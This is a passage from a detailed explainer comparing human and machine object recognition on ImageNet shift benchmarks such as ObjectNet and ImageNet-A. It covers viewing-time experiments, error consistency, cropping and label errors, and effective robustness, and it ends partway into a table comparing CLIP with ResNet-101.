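| 17 ms | 80.3% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
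| 50 ms | 79.7% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| 100 ms | 62.9% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| 150 ms | 53.3% | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| 250 ms | 44.8% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| 10 s | 27.0% | 57.4% | 70.1% |

These models date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones do better on ObjectNet overall. But a model can have a high average score and still fail on many of the photographs that take people longer to recognise, because both ImageNet and ObjectNet consist mostly of photographs that people find easy. The team estimates that slightly under 90% of a typical benchmark score comes from easy images.

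People were about as accurate on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, and the two sets had similar spreads of difficulty. ResNet-50 was 14 points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for photographs that people recognised in 17 milliseconds, and 38 points less accurate for those they needed ten seconds to recognise. For CLIP, the differences were only about 1 and 2 points. These findings are better evidence than the results from the original seven annotators that ObjectNet's photographs are much harder for ImageNet classifiers than for people.

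However, the experiment made ObjectNet easier than usual. The team cropped the photographs, which removed the clutter and most of the unusual room. They also used only ObjectNet photographs in which the cropped object was centred and clear, but applied no such rule to ImageNet's. People might be somewhat less accurate on complete, unselected ObjectNet photographs.

### Objects in unusual poses

Cropping an image does not change an object's pose, and people need extra time to recognise objects in unusual poses. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested 24 people on 147 computer-generated images of 51 objects from ImageNet's classes, shown upright or turned, with no background. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other twelve for 150 milliseconds. A flickering mask followed each image, and then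 they chose between two names. Afterwards they saw the same images again with no time limit, and took two seconds on average.

The researchers chose the images using the EfficientNet version that had lost the least accuracy in Abbas and Deny's earlier test of pose. They made 180 random rotations of each object and picked one that this network recognised and, where possible, one that it did not. The wrong name offered was the network's incorrect label or, if the network had been right, usually its second-ranked label. They excluded this network from the comparison.

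| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People at 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the vision networks. With only two choices, 69.8% is a low score. If people guessed whenever they did not recognise the object, the share they recognised was

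(0.698 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored within about a percentage point of people who had unlimited time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%. The researchers suggest that models of this kind may be able to check an image against the two names, as people can, or that Gemini's training data was different. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the 2024 versions tested here.

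The choice of images put the vision networks at a disadvantage. EfficientNet had failed to recognise almost half of the turned objects, although the researchers put its failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, and classifiers tend to share errors. The networks averaged 80.0% on the turned objects that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on those it had missed, while people did about equally well on both. If the images had matched the 14.5% failure rate, the networks would have averaged roughly 76%, still more than 20 points behind people with unlimited time.

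### Extra processing in the brain

One explanation for these results is that the brain does more processing on difficult images. A standard vision network is feed-forward, meaning it passes an image through its layers once. The visual system also has many recurrent connections, through which later stages send signals back to earlier ones. If recognising an overturned chair takes several rounds of these signals, a mask shown after 40 milliseconds would interrupt them.

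Some of the evidence fits this well. People recognised most upright objects after a 40-millisecond flash, so poor visibility alone does not explain their difficulty with turned ones. An unusual pose lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points at 40 milliseconds and 10 points at 150, but had no effect when they had unlimited time. According to earlier studies that Ollikka and colleagues cite, visual processing is mainly feed-forward for about the first 80 milliseconds, and recurrent signals follow. They also cite a 1985 experiment by Jolicoeur, in which the time people took to name a sketched object rose in proportion to its tilt.

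But a longer flash gives people both more information and more time. Signals from the eye are noisy, and coarse and fine details reach the brain at different speeds, so a person may need 150 milliseconds of input even if no signals flow backwards. Ollikka and colleagues list this gradual accumulation of evidence as a separate explanation, though they note that recurrent circuits might carry it out. An experiment that kept the flash at 40 milliseconds and only delayed the mask would help to separate the two explanations, because it would increase the processing time without changing the input.

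The results with unlimited viewing time are even harder to interpret, because people who have more than about a quarter of a second can move their eyes and inspect an object part by part. In the pose experiment, they had also seen the images before and could see the two names from the start. The researchers expected the earlier glimpse to make little difference, but the names could have helped people make sense of a strange view.

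The photographs that people take longest to recognise are also difficult for networks without recurrent connections. When Mayo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, it learned to classify those photographs later than others, and smaller changes to the pixels could make it misclassify them. A long viewing time may therefore partly reflect how unusual a photograph is, rather than a process that only brains have. CLIP's results are consistent with this, because it processes each image in a single pass but correctly classified 70% of the ObjectNet photographs that took people longest, compared with 27% for ResNet-50.

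Neither experiment recorded brain activity. They show that people need more time to recognise difficult images, as we would expect if the brain used recurrent processing, but the same results could arise without it.

### Answer format

Researchers at the University of Plymouth varied the viewing time and the form of the answer in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026). In their first experiment, 25 people saw 600 ObjectNet photographs from ten categories, each once for 50 milliseconds and once for 200. After each viewing, a mask appeared and people chose one of the ten category names. They were right 86% of the time at 50 milliseconds and 92% at 200.

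The researchers retrained the last layer of several ImageNet networks on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. They also tested CoCa, a 2022 model trained on captioned web images. For CoCa they used zero-shot classification, in which a model matches an image to written class names without training on the benchmark's labelled images. CoCa scored 92%, the same as people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Both scored higher than all the convolutional networks.

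In the second experiment, instead of choosing from a list, people typed the one word that best named the object they had seen, and the researchers judged whether it was right. The models had no equivalent task, so they chose from all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The third experiment used a list again, this time of nine names, and showed 398 people photographs from the same collection as the second.

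| Task | People, 50 ms | People, longer viewing | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten names | 86% | 92% (200 ms) | 92% |
| Nine names | 86% | – | 92% |
| Free naming (people) or 1,000 classes (CoCa) | 71% | 94% (no time limit) | 70% |

The photographs in the last two rows came from the same collection, but human accuracy at 50 milliseconds differed by 15 points between them and CoCa's by 22. A short list helps because a vague impression is often enough to rule out the other options. People who had to name the object themselves after a brief flash often called a helmet a ball, bowl, mug or plate, but those choosing from a list of nine did not have "ball" or "bowl" as options.

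Whether people or models do better therefore depends on the test. CoCa beats people when both choose from nine names and people see the image for 50 milliseconds. The two are about equal when people name the object freely after the same flash, and people are 24 points ahead when they can also look for as long as they want. The short list and brief flash help the models, especially those that the researchers had retrained for these categories. People benefit from unlimited time and from being able to use any word they like, whereas CoCa had to find the right one among 1,000.

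The Plymouth researchers also tested people on photographs cropped to the object. When people saw the photographs for 50 milliseconds, cropping raised accuracy in free naming from 71% to 83%, but without a time limit it made almost no difference (94% and 96%). People evidently can find an object in a cluttered room, but not always in a brief glance. Cropping helps models too.

Accuracy also varied widely between individuals. The 398 participants in the third experiment averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. CoCa's 92% was clearly above that average, but by less than half a standard deviation, so many participants must have done better than CoCa. Some of the spread probably comes from inattention, since the experiment was online and a few participants gave answers that hardly agreed with anyone else's.

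The researchers also compared how people's and models' accuracy varied across the nine categories, for example whether it was higher for bananas than for helmets. By their criterion, about 65% of the participants did equally well on all nine, and CoCa was the only model that did. This is weak evidence for their view that CoCa's recognition is closer to people's, because any observer who gets nearly everything right will do about equally well on every category, however it recognises the objects.

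### Choice of images

The photographs in the Plymouth experiments were easier for people than ObjectNet as a whole. For the first experiment, the researchers left out photographs in which the object was blurred, partly hidden or partly outside the frame. For the other two, they used only photographs that eight volunteers had all named the same way. A human score of 94% without a time limit is therefore to be expected, and it is not an estimate of people's accuracy on all of ObjectNet.

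The overall scores of the models, like those of people, depended on the choice of categories. The researchers deliberately included some that were hard for convolutional networks (plates, vases and baskets) and some that were easy for them, such as plungers. People did much better than those networks on the hard categories, but the networks did better on the easy ones when people saw each image for 50 milliseconds.

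Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered or unusual images. The people completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, an image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the participant chose from 16 broad categories such as dog, chair and aeroplane. To turn a model's 1,000 scores into one of these 16 answers, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet classes in each category.

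One of the 17 sets came from ImageNet-Sketch. Seven people each judged 800 of its drawings, and they were more robust than the models. The task was much easier than ImageNet-Sketch's own, because nobody had to tell dog breeds apart. But it directly tested the claim that people cope better with drawings than models do, which ImageNet-Sketch's makers had not checked. ImageNet-R contains some of the same drawings, but the experiment did not cover its paintings, toys or tattoos.

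People were also more accurate than the best models on silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs and cue-conflict images. The best models were more accurate on the other 12 sets, which included photographs that were rotated or had added noise, low contrast or false colours. Most of the sets on which people did better preserve an object's outline but remove its surface detail or make it misleading, so whether people or models are more accurate overall depends on which sets are included.

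Averaged over all 17 datasets, a vision transformer trained on 14 million images scored 73.3%, which was better than people did. The Noisy Student version of EfficientNet reached 82.9%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.9%. Models have improved since, and *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best now match or beat people even on distortions that were probably not in their training data.

The time limit may account for part of the models' lead. Geirhos and colleagues chose 200 milliseconds and a mask to limit recurrent processing, so that people and feed-forward networks could be compared on similar terms, and the Plymouth researchers chose their longer duration for the same reason. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might score higher with more time. But if recurrent signals begin after about 80 milliseconds, as the studies cited by Ollikka and colleagues suggest, a score at 200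 milliseconds already includes some of their effect. The limit would then fail to isolate feed-forward vision, while still being too strict to show what people can do.

The participants also had some advantages. They practised on 320 ordinary images, with a beep after each mistake, and could earn a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy. Most of the models had never trained on images altered in these ways.

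### Errors on the same images

Two observers can have the same accuracy but fail on different images. A simple comparison is to count how often both are right or both are wrong, but this figure is high for any two accurate observers. Error consistency corrects for that. It measures how far two observers err on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

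Agreement here means the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If the observers' accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose that a person and a model each classify 92 of 100 images correctly. The expected agreement is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.853. Each has made eight errors, and the result depends on how many of those fall on the same images:

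| Shared errors | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even with no errors in common, the two agree on 84% of the images. A value of 0 means they share as many errors as expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

As in earlier studies, most of the models that Geirhos and colleagues tested shared more errors with one another than with people. On the drawings, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 with VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 0.67 with a vision transformer, which has a very different design. It had only 0.44 with a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images. The researchers suggest that models trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design.

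On the drawings, some models with much larger training sets, including CLIP, agreed with people more than with standard models. Across all 17 sets, though, more accurate models did not reliably make more human-like errors. Noisy Student was the most accurate model by a wide margin, but its average error consistency with people was 0.17, lower than ResNet-50's 0.21. CLIP had the highest, at 0.28. Accuracy and error consistency rose together only on the five sets where people were still more accurate than the models.

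The pose experiment produced a similar result. People who saw each image for 40 milliseconds were almost exactly as accurate on rotated objects as the five vision networks, but the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with people's. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of the stretcher's thin legs, while most people recognised it. The networks easily recognised a jellyfish, but people who saw it briefly tended to mistake it for a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry rely on overall structure and networks on detail. They based this on a few examples that they interpreted afterwards, so it is still a hypothesis, and testing it would require an experiment that varies shape and texture separately.

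*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* appears to contradict these findings. In the nine-name experiment, CoCa agreed with people even more than people agreed with one another. But the Plymouth researchers measured how often two observers gave the same answer, corrected for guessing, and two accurate observers will usually give the same answer because it is the right one. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large this effect is. If CoCa is right 92% of the time, a person 86%, and their errors are completely unrelated, they will give the same answer on about 79% of the images. With nine equally common answers, the corrected figure is

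(0.79 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.77

Reported agreement with people was between 0.77 and 0.82 for CoCa and the vision transformers. The same calculation gives 0.71 for two people who are each right 86% of the time. CoCa would therefore agree with people more than people agree with one another simply by making fewer mistakes. The researchers caution that higher accuracy can raise agreement, and note that people and models often gave different wrong answers to the same photograph.

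Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human data that Geirhos and colleagues had collected on programmed distortions such as blur and noise. They grouped the distortions by how much each one reduced human accuracy, to compare errors at similar levels of difficulty. Vision-language models such as CLIP came closest to people overall, but no model's errors agreed with people's as well as people's errors agreed with one another. In the most extreme conditions, people were guessing and their errors had little in common, so a model's low agreement with people on those images is not evidence that it fails differently from them.

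## Recognition errors, framing errors and label errors

The case against the human-level claim depends on classifiers having failed to recognise the objects in the four test sets. But a classifier can recognise an object and still be marked wrong, because the photograph shows several things or because the label is faulty. Cropping the photographs to the labelled object raises accuracy by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but ImageNet classifiers still score well below their results on ImageNet. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of cropping on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

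### One photograph, three kinds of error

A phone photograph labelled "teapot" might show a kitchen worktop with a toaster in the middle, a banana beside it, and the teapot on its side near the bottom edge.

A recognition error is a failure to identify an object even in a good view of it. For example, if a classifier labels a teapot "piggy bank" when given a photograph cropped to the teapot, the rest of the picture can't explain the mistake.

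A framing error comes from what surrounds the object or from how the image is cropped. If a photograph labelled "teapot" also shows a toaster, the classifier may output "toaster", which correctly names an object in the picture but not the labelled one. Cropping may also remove the teapot before the image reaches the classifier. The standard preparation for an ImageNet classifier shrinks an image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre. A tall phone photograph with sides in the ratio 9 to 16 becomes 256 by 455 pixels, so the square covers only the middle half of its height and leaves out a teapot near the top or bottom.

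A label error is a mistake in the label a dataset records for a picture. If the worker photographed a coffeepot instead of a teapot and the reviewers missed it, the picture is wrongly labelled "teapot". A picture can also have several correct labels when the dataset records only one. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, they gave eight labels, including "desk", "cellular telephone" and "window shade", to a photograph originally labelled only "computer mouse".

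Framing errors and label errors overlap. If a picture labelled "teapot" also shows a toaster, the answer "toaster" is a framing error when the task is to name the teapot, and a label error when the task is to name any object in the picture. Researchers can check the label, crop the picture to the object, and treat whatever the classifier still gets wrong as a recognition error. But cropping is an imperfect test because it can remove surroundings that help identify the object. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin, where a festival setting suggests that one is body paint and a beach suggests that the other is sunscreen.

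### ObjectNet without the clutter

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, argued that ObjectNet's makers had confused two tasks, recognising an object and finding it in a scene. ImageNet's photographs mostly show one object from close up, whereas ObjectNet's show cluttered rooms, so a classifier also has to find the object. To separate the tasks, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the 113 classes that the two datasets share. Six networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-152, then classified both the whole photographs and the contents of the boxes.

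All six networks were about 20 to 30 percentage points more accurate on the boxes. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every network, with or without boxes, apparently because most of the photographs show a single pin in someone's hand.

It is less clear how much of the original drop this explains. The networks scored lower on whole photographs in Borji's test than in the ObjectNet paper, possibly because Barbu and colleagues had combined predictions from several altered copies of each image. The boxes gave a gain of only 10 to 15 points over the ObjectNet paper's higher scores. Borji then assumed that boxes could add at most 30 points to those scores, and concluded that a gap of at least 15 would remain. This extrapolation starts from the upper end of the original drop of 40 to 45 points, and starting from 40 would leave a gap of 10.

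The comparison also sets cropped ObjectNet photographs against uncropped ImageNet ones. Mayo and colleagues cropped both sets in their viewing-time experiment, and ResNet-50 was still much less accurate on ObjectNet. This supports Borji's conclusion that a substantial gap remains.

Borji tested whether clutter hurts these networks only because they learned from tidy photographs. The test used ten classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and a small network already trained on ImageNet. One copy of the network trained further on whole scenes, another on objects cropped to a rectangle, and a third on objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. When tested on the same kind of picture they had trained on, the copies scored 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3% respectively. Clutter therefore lowered accuracy by about 11 points even after training on cluttered scenes. The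 difference between rectangles and outlines amounts to only about seven of the 300 test images.

### Whether people had the same task

Barbu and colleagues' preliminary figure of 95% only partly supports one reply to Borji, that people also see the whole scene and still name the target. According to Borji, they had asked people to mention the objects present in the scene. If the target is a teapot, a person who lists a toaster, a banana and a teapot has named it, while a classifier that answers "toaster" is wrong. The 95% does not show that people would pick the teapot if they could give only one answer.

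Top-5 accuracy makes the two tasks more alike, and the drop on ObjectNet was just as large by this measure, which suggests that clutter doesn't explain the whole drop. But a classifier's five guesses may all correctly name objects in the picture and still not include the label.

The Plymouth researchers' free-naming experiment is a better test, because people gave one name per photograph. They were nearly always right when they had no time limit. When they saw the object only briefly, isolating it helped them too. But the experiment used only photographs that all volunteers had named alike, which would exclude a photograph of a worktop that some called "toaster" and others "teapot".

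The reply therefore holds for photographs with an obvious subject. For the others, people and classifiers would need the same instruction. One option is to accept the name of any object in the scene from either, which requires a full list of the objects in every photograph. ObjectNet had no such lists in 2021, and Borji recommended making them.

### Background and object size in ImageNet-A

Li and colleagues suspected that backgrounds made many of ImageNet-A's photographs difficult. Some backgrounds are cluttered, some are unusual for the object (such as a shore behind a stingray), and some fill so much of the picture that the object is tiny. Ten volunteers cropped the photographs by hand. They dropped 127 photographs that showed objects from several classes or that they could not recognise even when they knew the label. The table shows top-1 accuracy before and after cropping.

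| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained partly on adversarial examples | 44.7% | 59.6% |

ResNet-50 was bound to gain something, because it started from zero by design and almost any change to the pictures would correct some of its answers. This effect is probably small, since a retrained ResNet-50 scored only about 2% on the uncropped photographs. The other networks in the table, which played no part in the selection, also gained 11 to 29 points.

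Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the crop is stretched to the network's usual input size. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by giving ResNet-50 smaller inputs that kept each object at roughly its original size in pixels. Accuracy was 16.9%. By this measure, removing the background accounts for about 17 of the 25 points and enlarging the object for the other 8. The background's share may be larger, because a network trained on images 224 pixels wide probably loses some accuracy on much smaller ones.

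Classifiers can regain part of the lost accuracy without a person cropping the photograph to show where the target is. Li and colleagues trained object detectors that propose regions of the picture, classify each region, and return the class with the highest confidence. A detector built on ResNet-50 scored 10.2%, compared with 3.9% for ResNet-50 alone at the same resolution. A detector built on the best EfficientNet scored 54.0%, compared with 44.7% for that EfficientNet alone.

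Li and colleagues also gave two annotators ImageNet-A-Plus, the cropped set. The best network scored 49.6%, 27 to 30 points below the annotators. Poor framing can hardly explain this gap, because the pictures were cropped to normal proportions. But the researchers had again removed every picture that ResNet-50 recognised, so the selection objection applies here too.

In *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) ran a smaller test on 393 ImageNet-A photographs from 11 classes. Cropping the photographs raised accuracy in every class, even though the crops had low resolution.

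### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, measured how many images a classifier gets right when given the best possible crop of each. They resized each image to 36 sizes and took nine square crops at each size, centred on the points of a 3 by 3 grid. This gave 324 versions of each image, some zoomed in and others zoomed out. They counted an image as correctly classified if the classifier was right about any version.

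The result is an upper bound on accuracy, because choosing the best crop requires knowing the answer. If a classifier answers "toaster" for 323 versions of the kitchen photograph and "teapot" for one, it gets full credit, but a user without the label would have no reason to trust the one correct answer.

With so many attempts, luck can also produce a high figure. Suppose that a program guesses at random among ImageNet-A's 200 classes, once for each version. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives its chance of being right at least once:

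1 − (199/200)³²⁴ ≈ 0.80, or 80%.

ResNet-50 reached only 67% on ImageNet-A, less than random guessing would, so the figure cannot be read as a score. This does not make the model worse than guessing, because overlapping crops tend to produce the same answer, whereas random guesses are independent.

A real score needs a rule for choosing the crop without using the label. One rule Taesiri and colleagues tried was to take the most confident answer among the zoomed-in versions. The table compares the results for ResNet-50.

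| | Standard crop | Most confident zoomed-in crop | Right on any of 324 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.8% | 73.2% | 96.8% |
| ObjectNet | 36.2% | 34.6% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.2% | 16.1% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4% | 33.6% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.9% | 16.9% | 47.6% |

The rule helped only on ImageNet-A, where the object is often small and near the middle. Simply enlarging the centre of every ImageNet-A photograph raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 14.6%. Results with Borji's boxes showed that locating the object improved accuracy far more on ObjectNet, but this rule did not locate it correctly there.

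The upper bound is more informative about the images it excludes, which ResNet-50 got wrong in every version. These made up 23% of ObjectNet, 33% of ImageNet-A, 31% of ImageNet-R and 52% of ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 3% of ImageNet. Better framing is unlikely to help with many of these images, so most of them must involve recognition errors or label errors.

Label errors seem to be common among the images that classifiers still get wrong. To build a new test set, Taesiri and colleagues gathered images that one CLIP model misclassified in all 324 versions of the image. The images came from the four test sets, as well as from ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and distorted copies of ImageNet photographs. After the researchers discarded obviously unusable images, such as an all-black picture labelled "great white shark", 13,630 remained. Annotators rejected the labels of 2,280, and the researchers estimate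 that 14.7% of the labels in the final set of 10,980 are still faulty. These figures suggest that around 30% of the 13,630 images had a doubtful label. As classifiers improve, label errors will make up a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

Zooming in on the centre of the picture raised the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A but lowered CLIP's on both. Corrections measured on older classifiers may therefore not apply to later models.

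### Wrong and incomplete labels

Estimates of label errors in ImageNet's validation set range from under 2% to about 20%. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators checked 10,000 images, and in 150 of them no annotator thought the labelled object was present. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites an error rate of 6% for the whole set and 12% for a group of mostly wildlife classes. In some of those classes, more than 90% of the labels were wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives a figure of about 20%.

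The estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) describes the 20% as labels with various issues, a broader category than incorrect labels. The 2026 relabelling found 12% of labels incorrect, and 3.8% of the images contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

Correcting these labels hardly changes the scores of the best ImageNet classifiers, but it raises those of the general-purpose models tested. In the 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, went from 91.3% to 91.4%, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that answers in words, went from 72.5% to 77.6%. When Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 625 classes in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), GPT-4o gained 6 points and EVA-02 gained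 nothing. A likely reason is that models trained on ImageNet learn its labelling habits, including the mistaken ones. The original labels make general-purpose models' ImageNet scores too low, so any drop measured from those scores is too small.

Older classifiers gain more accuracy on ImageNet when its labels are corrected. Taesiri and colleagues report that ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 75.8% to 82.6% under ReaL, an earlier relabelling of ImageNet that accepts any of several correct labels. Correcting labels can therefore increase the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to another test set, if accuracy rises more on ImageNet than on the other set.

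For the four test sets, Volkov and colleagues estimated the minimum number of wrong labels with the help of two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, whose errors are largely unrelated. If both give the same answer and it differs from the label, the label is suspect. Sometimes both models are wrong, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened on ImageNet, where they had corrected labels:

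wrong labels ≥ (disagreement with labels − joint error rate on ImageNet) × images on which the models agree

For ObjectNet, this gives (8.96% − 5.30%) × 11,916 ≈ 436. The results for all four sets were:

| | Images | Estimated minimum of wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet (shared classes) | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
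| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |

These are minimums only if the two models are jointly wrong no more often on the four sets than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that mislead classifiers. The corrected ImageNet labels also accept any prominent object in the picture, while the test sets accept only one. If both models call the kitchen photograph a toaster, the method counts the label "teapot" as wrong even though the picture shows a teapot. The method can also undercount, because it misses faulty labels on images where the models disagree. The volunteers who cropped ImageNet-A rejected only 1.7% of its photographs, but they could see the label, which makes people more likely to accept it.

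While drawing the boxes, Borji also found mislabelled ObjectNet photographs, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray, but did not count them. More often, two classes were hard to tell apart, such as "envelope" and "letter", or "bath towel" and "dishrag".

If the estimates are roughly right, correcting the labels would raise a classifier's accuracy on any of the four sets by at most about 6 points. It would gain that much only if it had already given the right answer for every mislabeled picture.

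### How much of each drop is left

The table sets the original drops beside the corrections, in percentage points.

| | Original drop | Left after cropping to the object | Most that label correction could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet, networks of 2012 to 2018 | 40–45 | at least 10–15 (extrapolated) | about 2 |
| ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 | about 90 | about 65 | about 6 |
| ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | 56 | not measured | about 2 |
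| ImageNet-Sketch, AlexNet | about 45 | not measured | about 6 |

The 65-point figure for ImageNet-A assumes a baseline of 90% on ordinary photographs. For the best EfficientNet, the same calculation gives about 30 points.

Framing probably matters less for renditions, because a drawing or painting usually has one subject that fills the picture. Zooming in lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Classifiers got 1% to 3% of ImageNet-Sketch's drawings right only when the picture was zoomed out, sometimes because the standard crop had cut off part of an animal's body.

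Among the relabelled ImageNet photographs, Volkov and colleagues marked 410 whose only labelled object was a rendition, such as a toy or a drawing. With corrected labels, EfficientNetV2 was 9.8 points less accurate on these than on all single-label images, and EVA-02 was 4.2 points less accurate. So renditions are still harder when the label is right and the image has no other labelled object. These differences are much smaller than the 56-point difference for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, but EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 are newer and had trained on some of the same kinds of image.

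Some ImageNet-Sketch drawings may be too sparse for people to identify. Cropping and relabelling cannot help with these, and nobody appears to have measured how many there are.

Volkov and colleagues did not rescore any classifier on the four sets, and nobody appears to have corrected any of the sets for both framing and labels. Adding the separate corrections would count some images twice. The kitchen photograph, for example, could count both as an error that cropping fixes and as a suspected wrong label.

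## Effective robustness and the scores of later models

Scores on all four test sets have risen a lot since 2019. In 2022, a model trained on captioned web images reached 90% on ImageNet-A, matching the rough human estimate for that set. On ObjectNet, a version of a 2025 model scored 87.5%, compared with a human estimate of about 95%. But these gains may reflect improvement on every kind of image, rather than a better ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

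### Accuracy beyond what ImageNet predicts

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points to the shift while the first loses only 5. To take the starting accuracy into account, they define

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy predicted from ImageNet accuracy

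Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on ImageNet usually score 65% on the shifted images, and those that score 90% usually score 79%. A model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on the shifted images then has an effective robustness of +10 points, and a model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −3 points.

Taori and colleagues based the prediction on 78 standard models, trained only on ImageNet and without any method meant to improve robustness. They plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on the shifted set and fitted a straight line. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

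A line drawn in plain percentages breaks down at the extremes. The one that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNetV2 predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below about 18% on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues instead convert each accuracy p, written as a fraction, to its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The line then has the form

logit(predicted accuracy) = a × logit(ImageNet accuracy) + b

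with separate values of a and b for each test set. Converting the result back always gives a figure between 0% and 100%. The logit also stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 50% to 60% counts for as much as going from 90% to 93%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best linear fits. For ImageNetV2 the line explained almost all of the variation between standard models (r² = 1.00), and for ObjectNet 95% of it.

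On the logit scale, even a model with no effective robustness can gain more on shifted images than on ImageNet. If a is 1, a standard model with 80% on ImageNet and 60% on a shifted set gains about 1.5 points on the shifted set for each extra point on ImageNet, because

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 1.5

A shrinking gap is therefore not enough to show that a new model is more robust.

Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images, and on as few as 125 of its classes. These models were less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but they stayed on the line. Training on more images of the same kind therefore seems to raise accuracy on both test sets without moving a model above the line.

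Effective robustness can also rise because a model gets worse. If a training method lowers ImageNet accuracy a lot and accuracy on drawings only a little, the accuracy predicted for drawings falls more than the actual accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set when a method is applied to the same model. On ImageNet-R, their adversarially trained model with the noise-removing component had an effective robustness of 22.7 points but a relative robustness of only 5.7. If the original model's accuracy matched its prediction, the other 17 points came from a lower prediction.

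### Why ImageNet-A departs from the line

No single line fits the ImageNet-A results, because filtering the images with ResNet-50 puts a bend in the plot at that network's accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted one line on each side of the bend.

This makes effective robustness on ImageNet-A hard to interpret. Above the bend, the line is so steep that a small error in a model's ImageNet accuracy changes the prediction a lot. The steep slope also means that ordinary progress on ImageNet was enough to produce large gains on ImageNet-A. An EfficientNet trained only on ImageNet's images, some of them altered to cause errors, had already reached 44.7%.

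### CLIP and a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet score

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example of high effective robustness. It consists of one network for images and one for text. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's article announcing the model, it learned to pick which of 32,768 text snippets belonged to an image.

For zero-shot classification, a tester gives CLIP a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one that matches the picture best. Its makers compared their best version with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy:

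| | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
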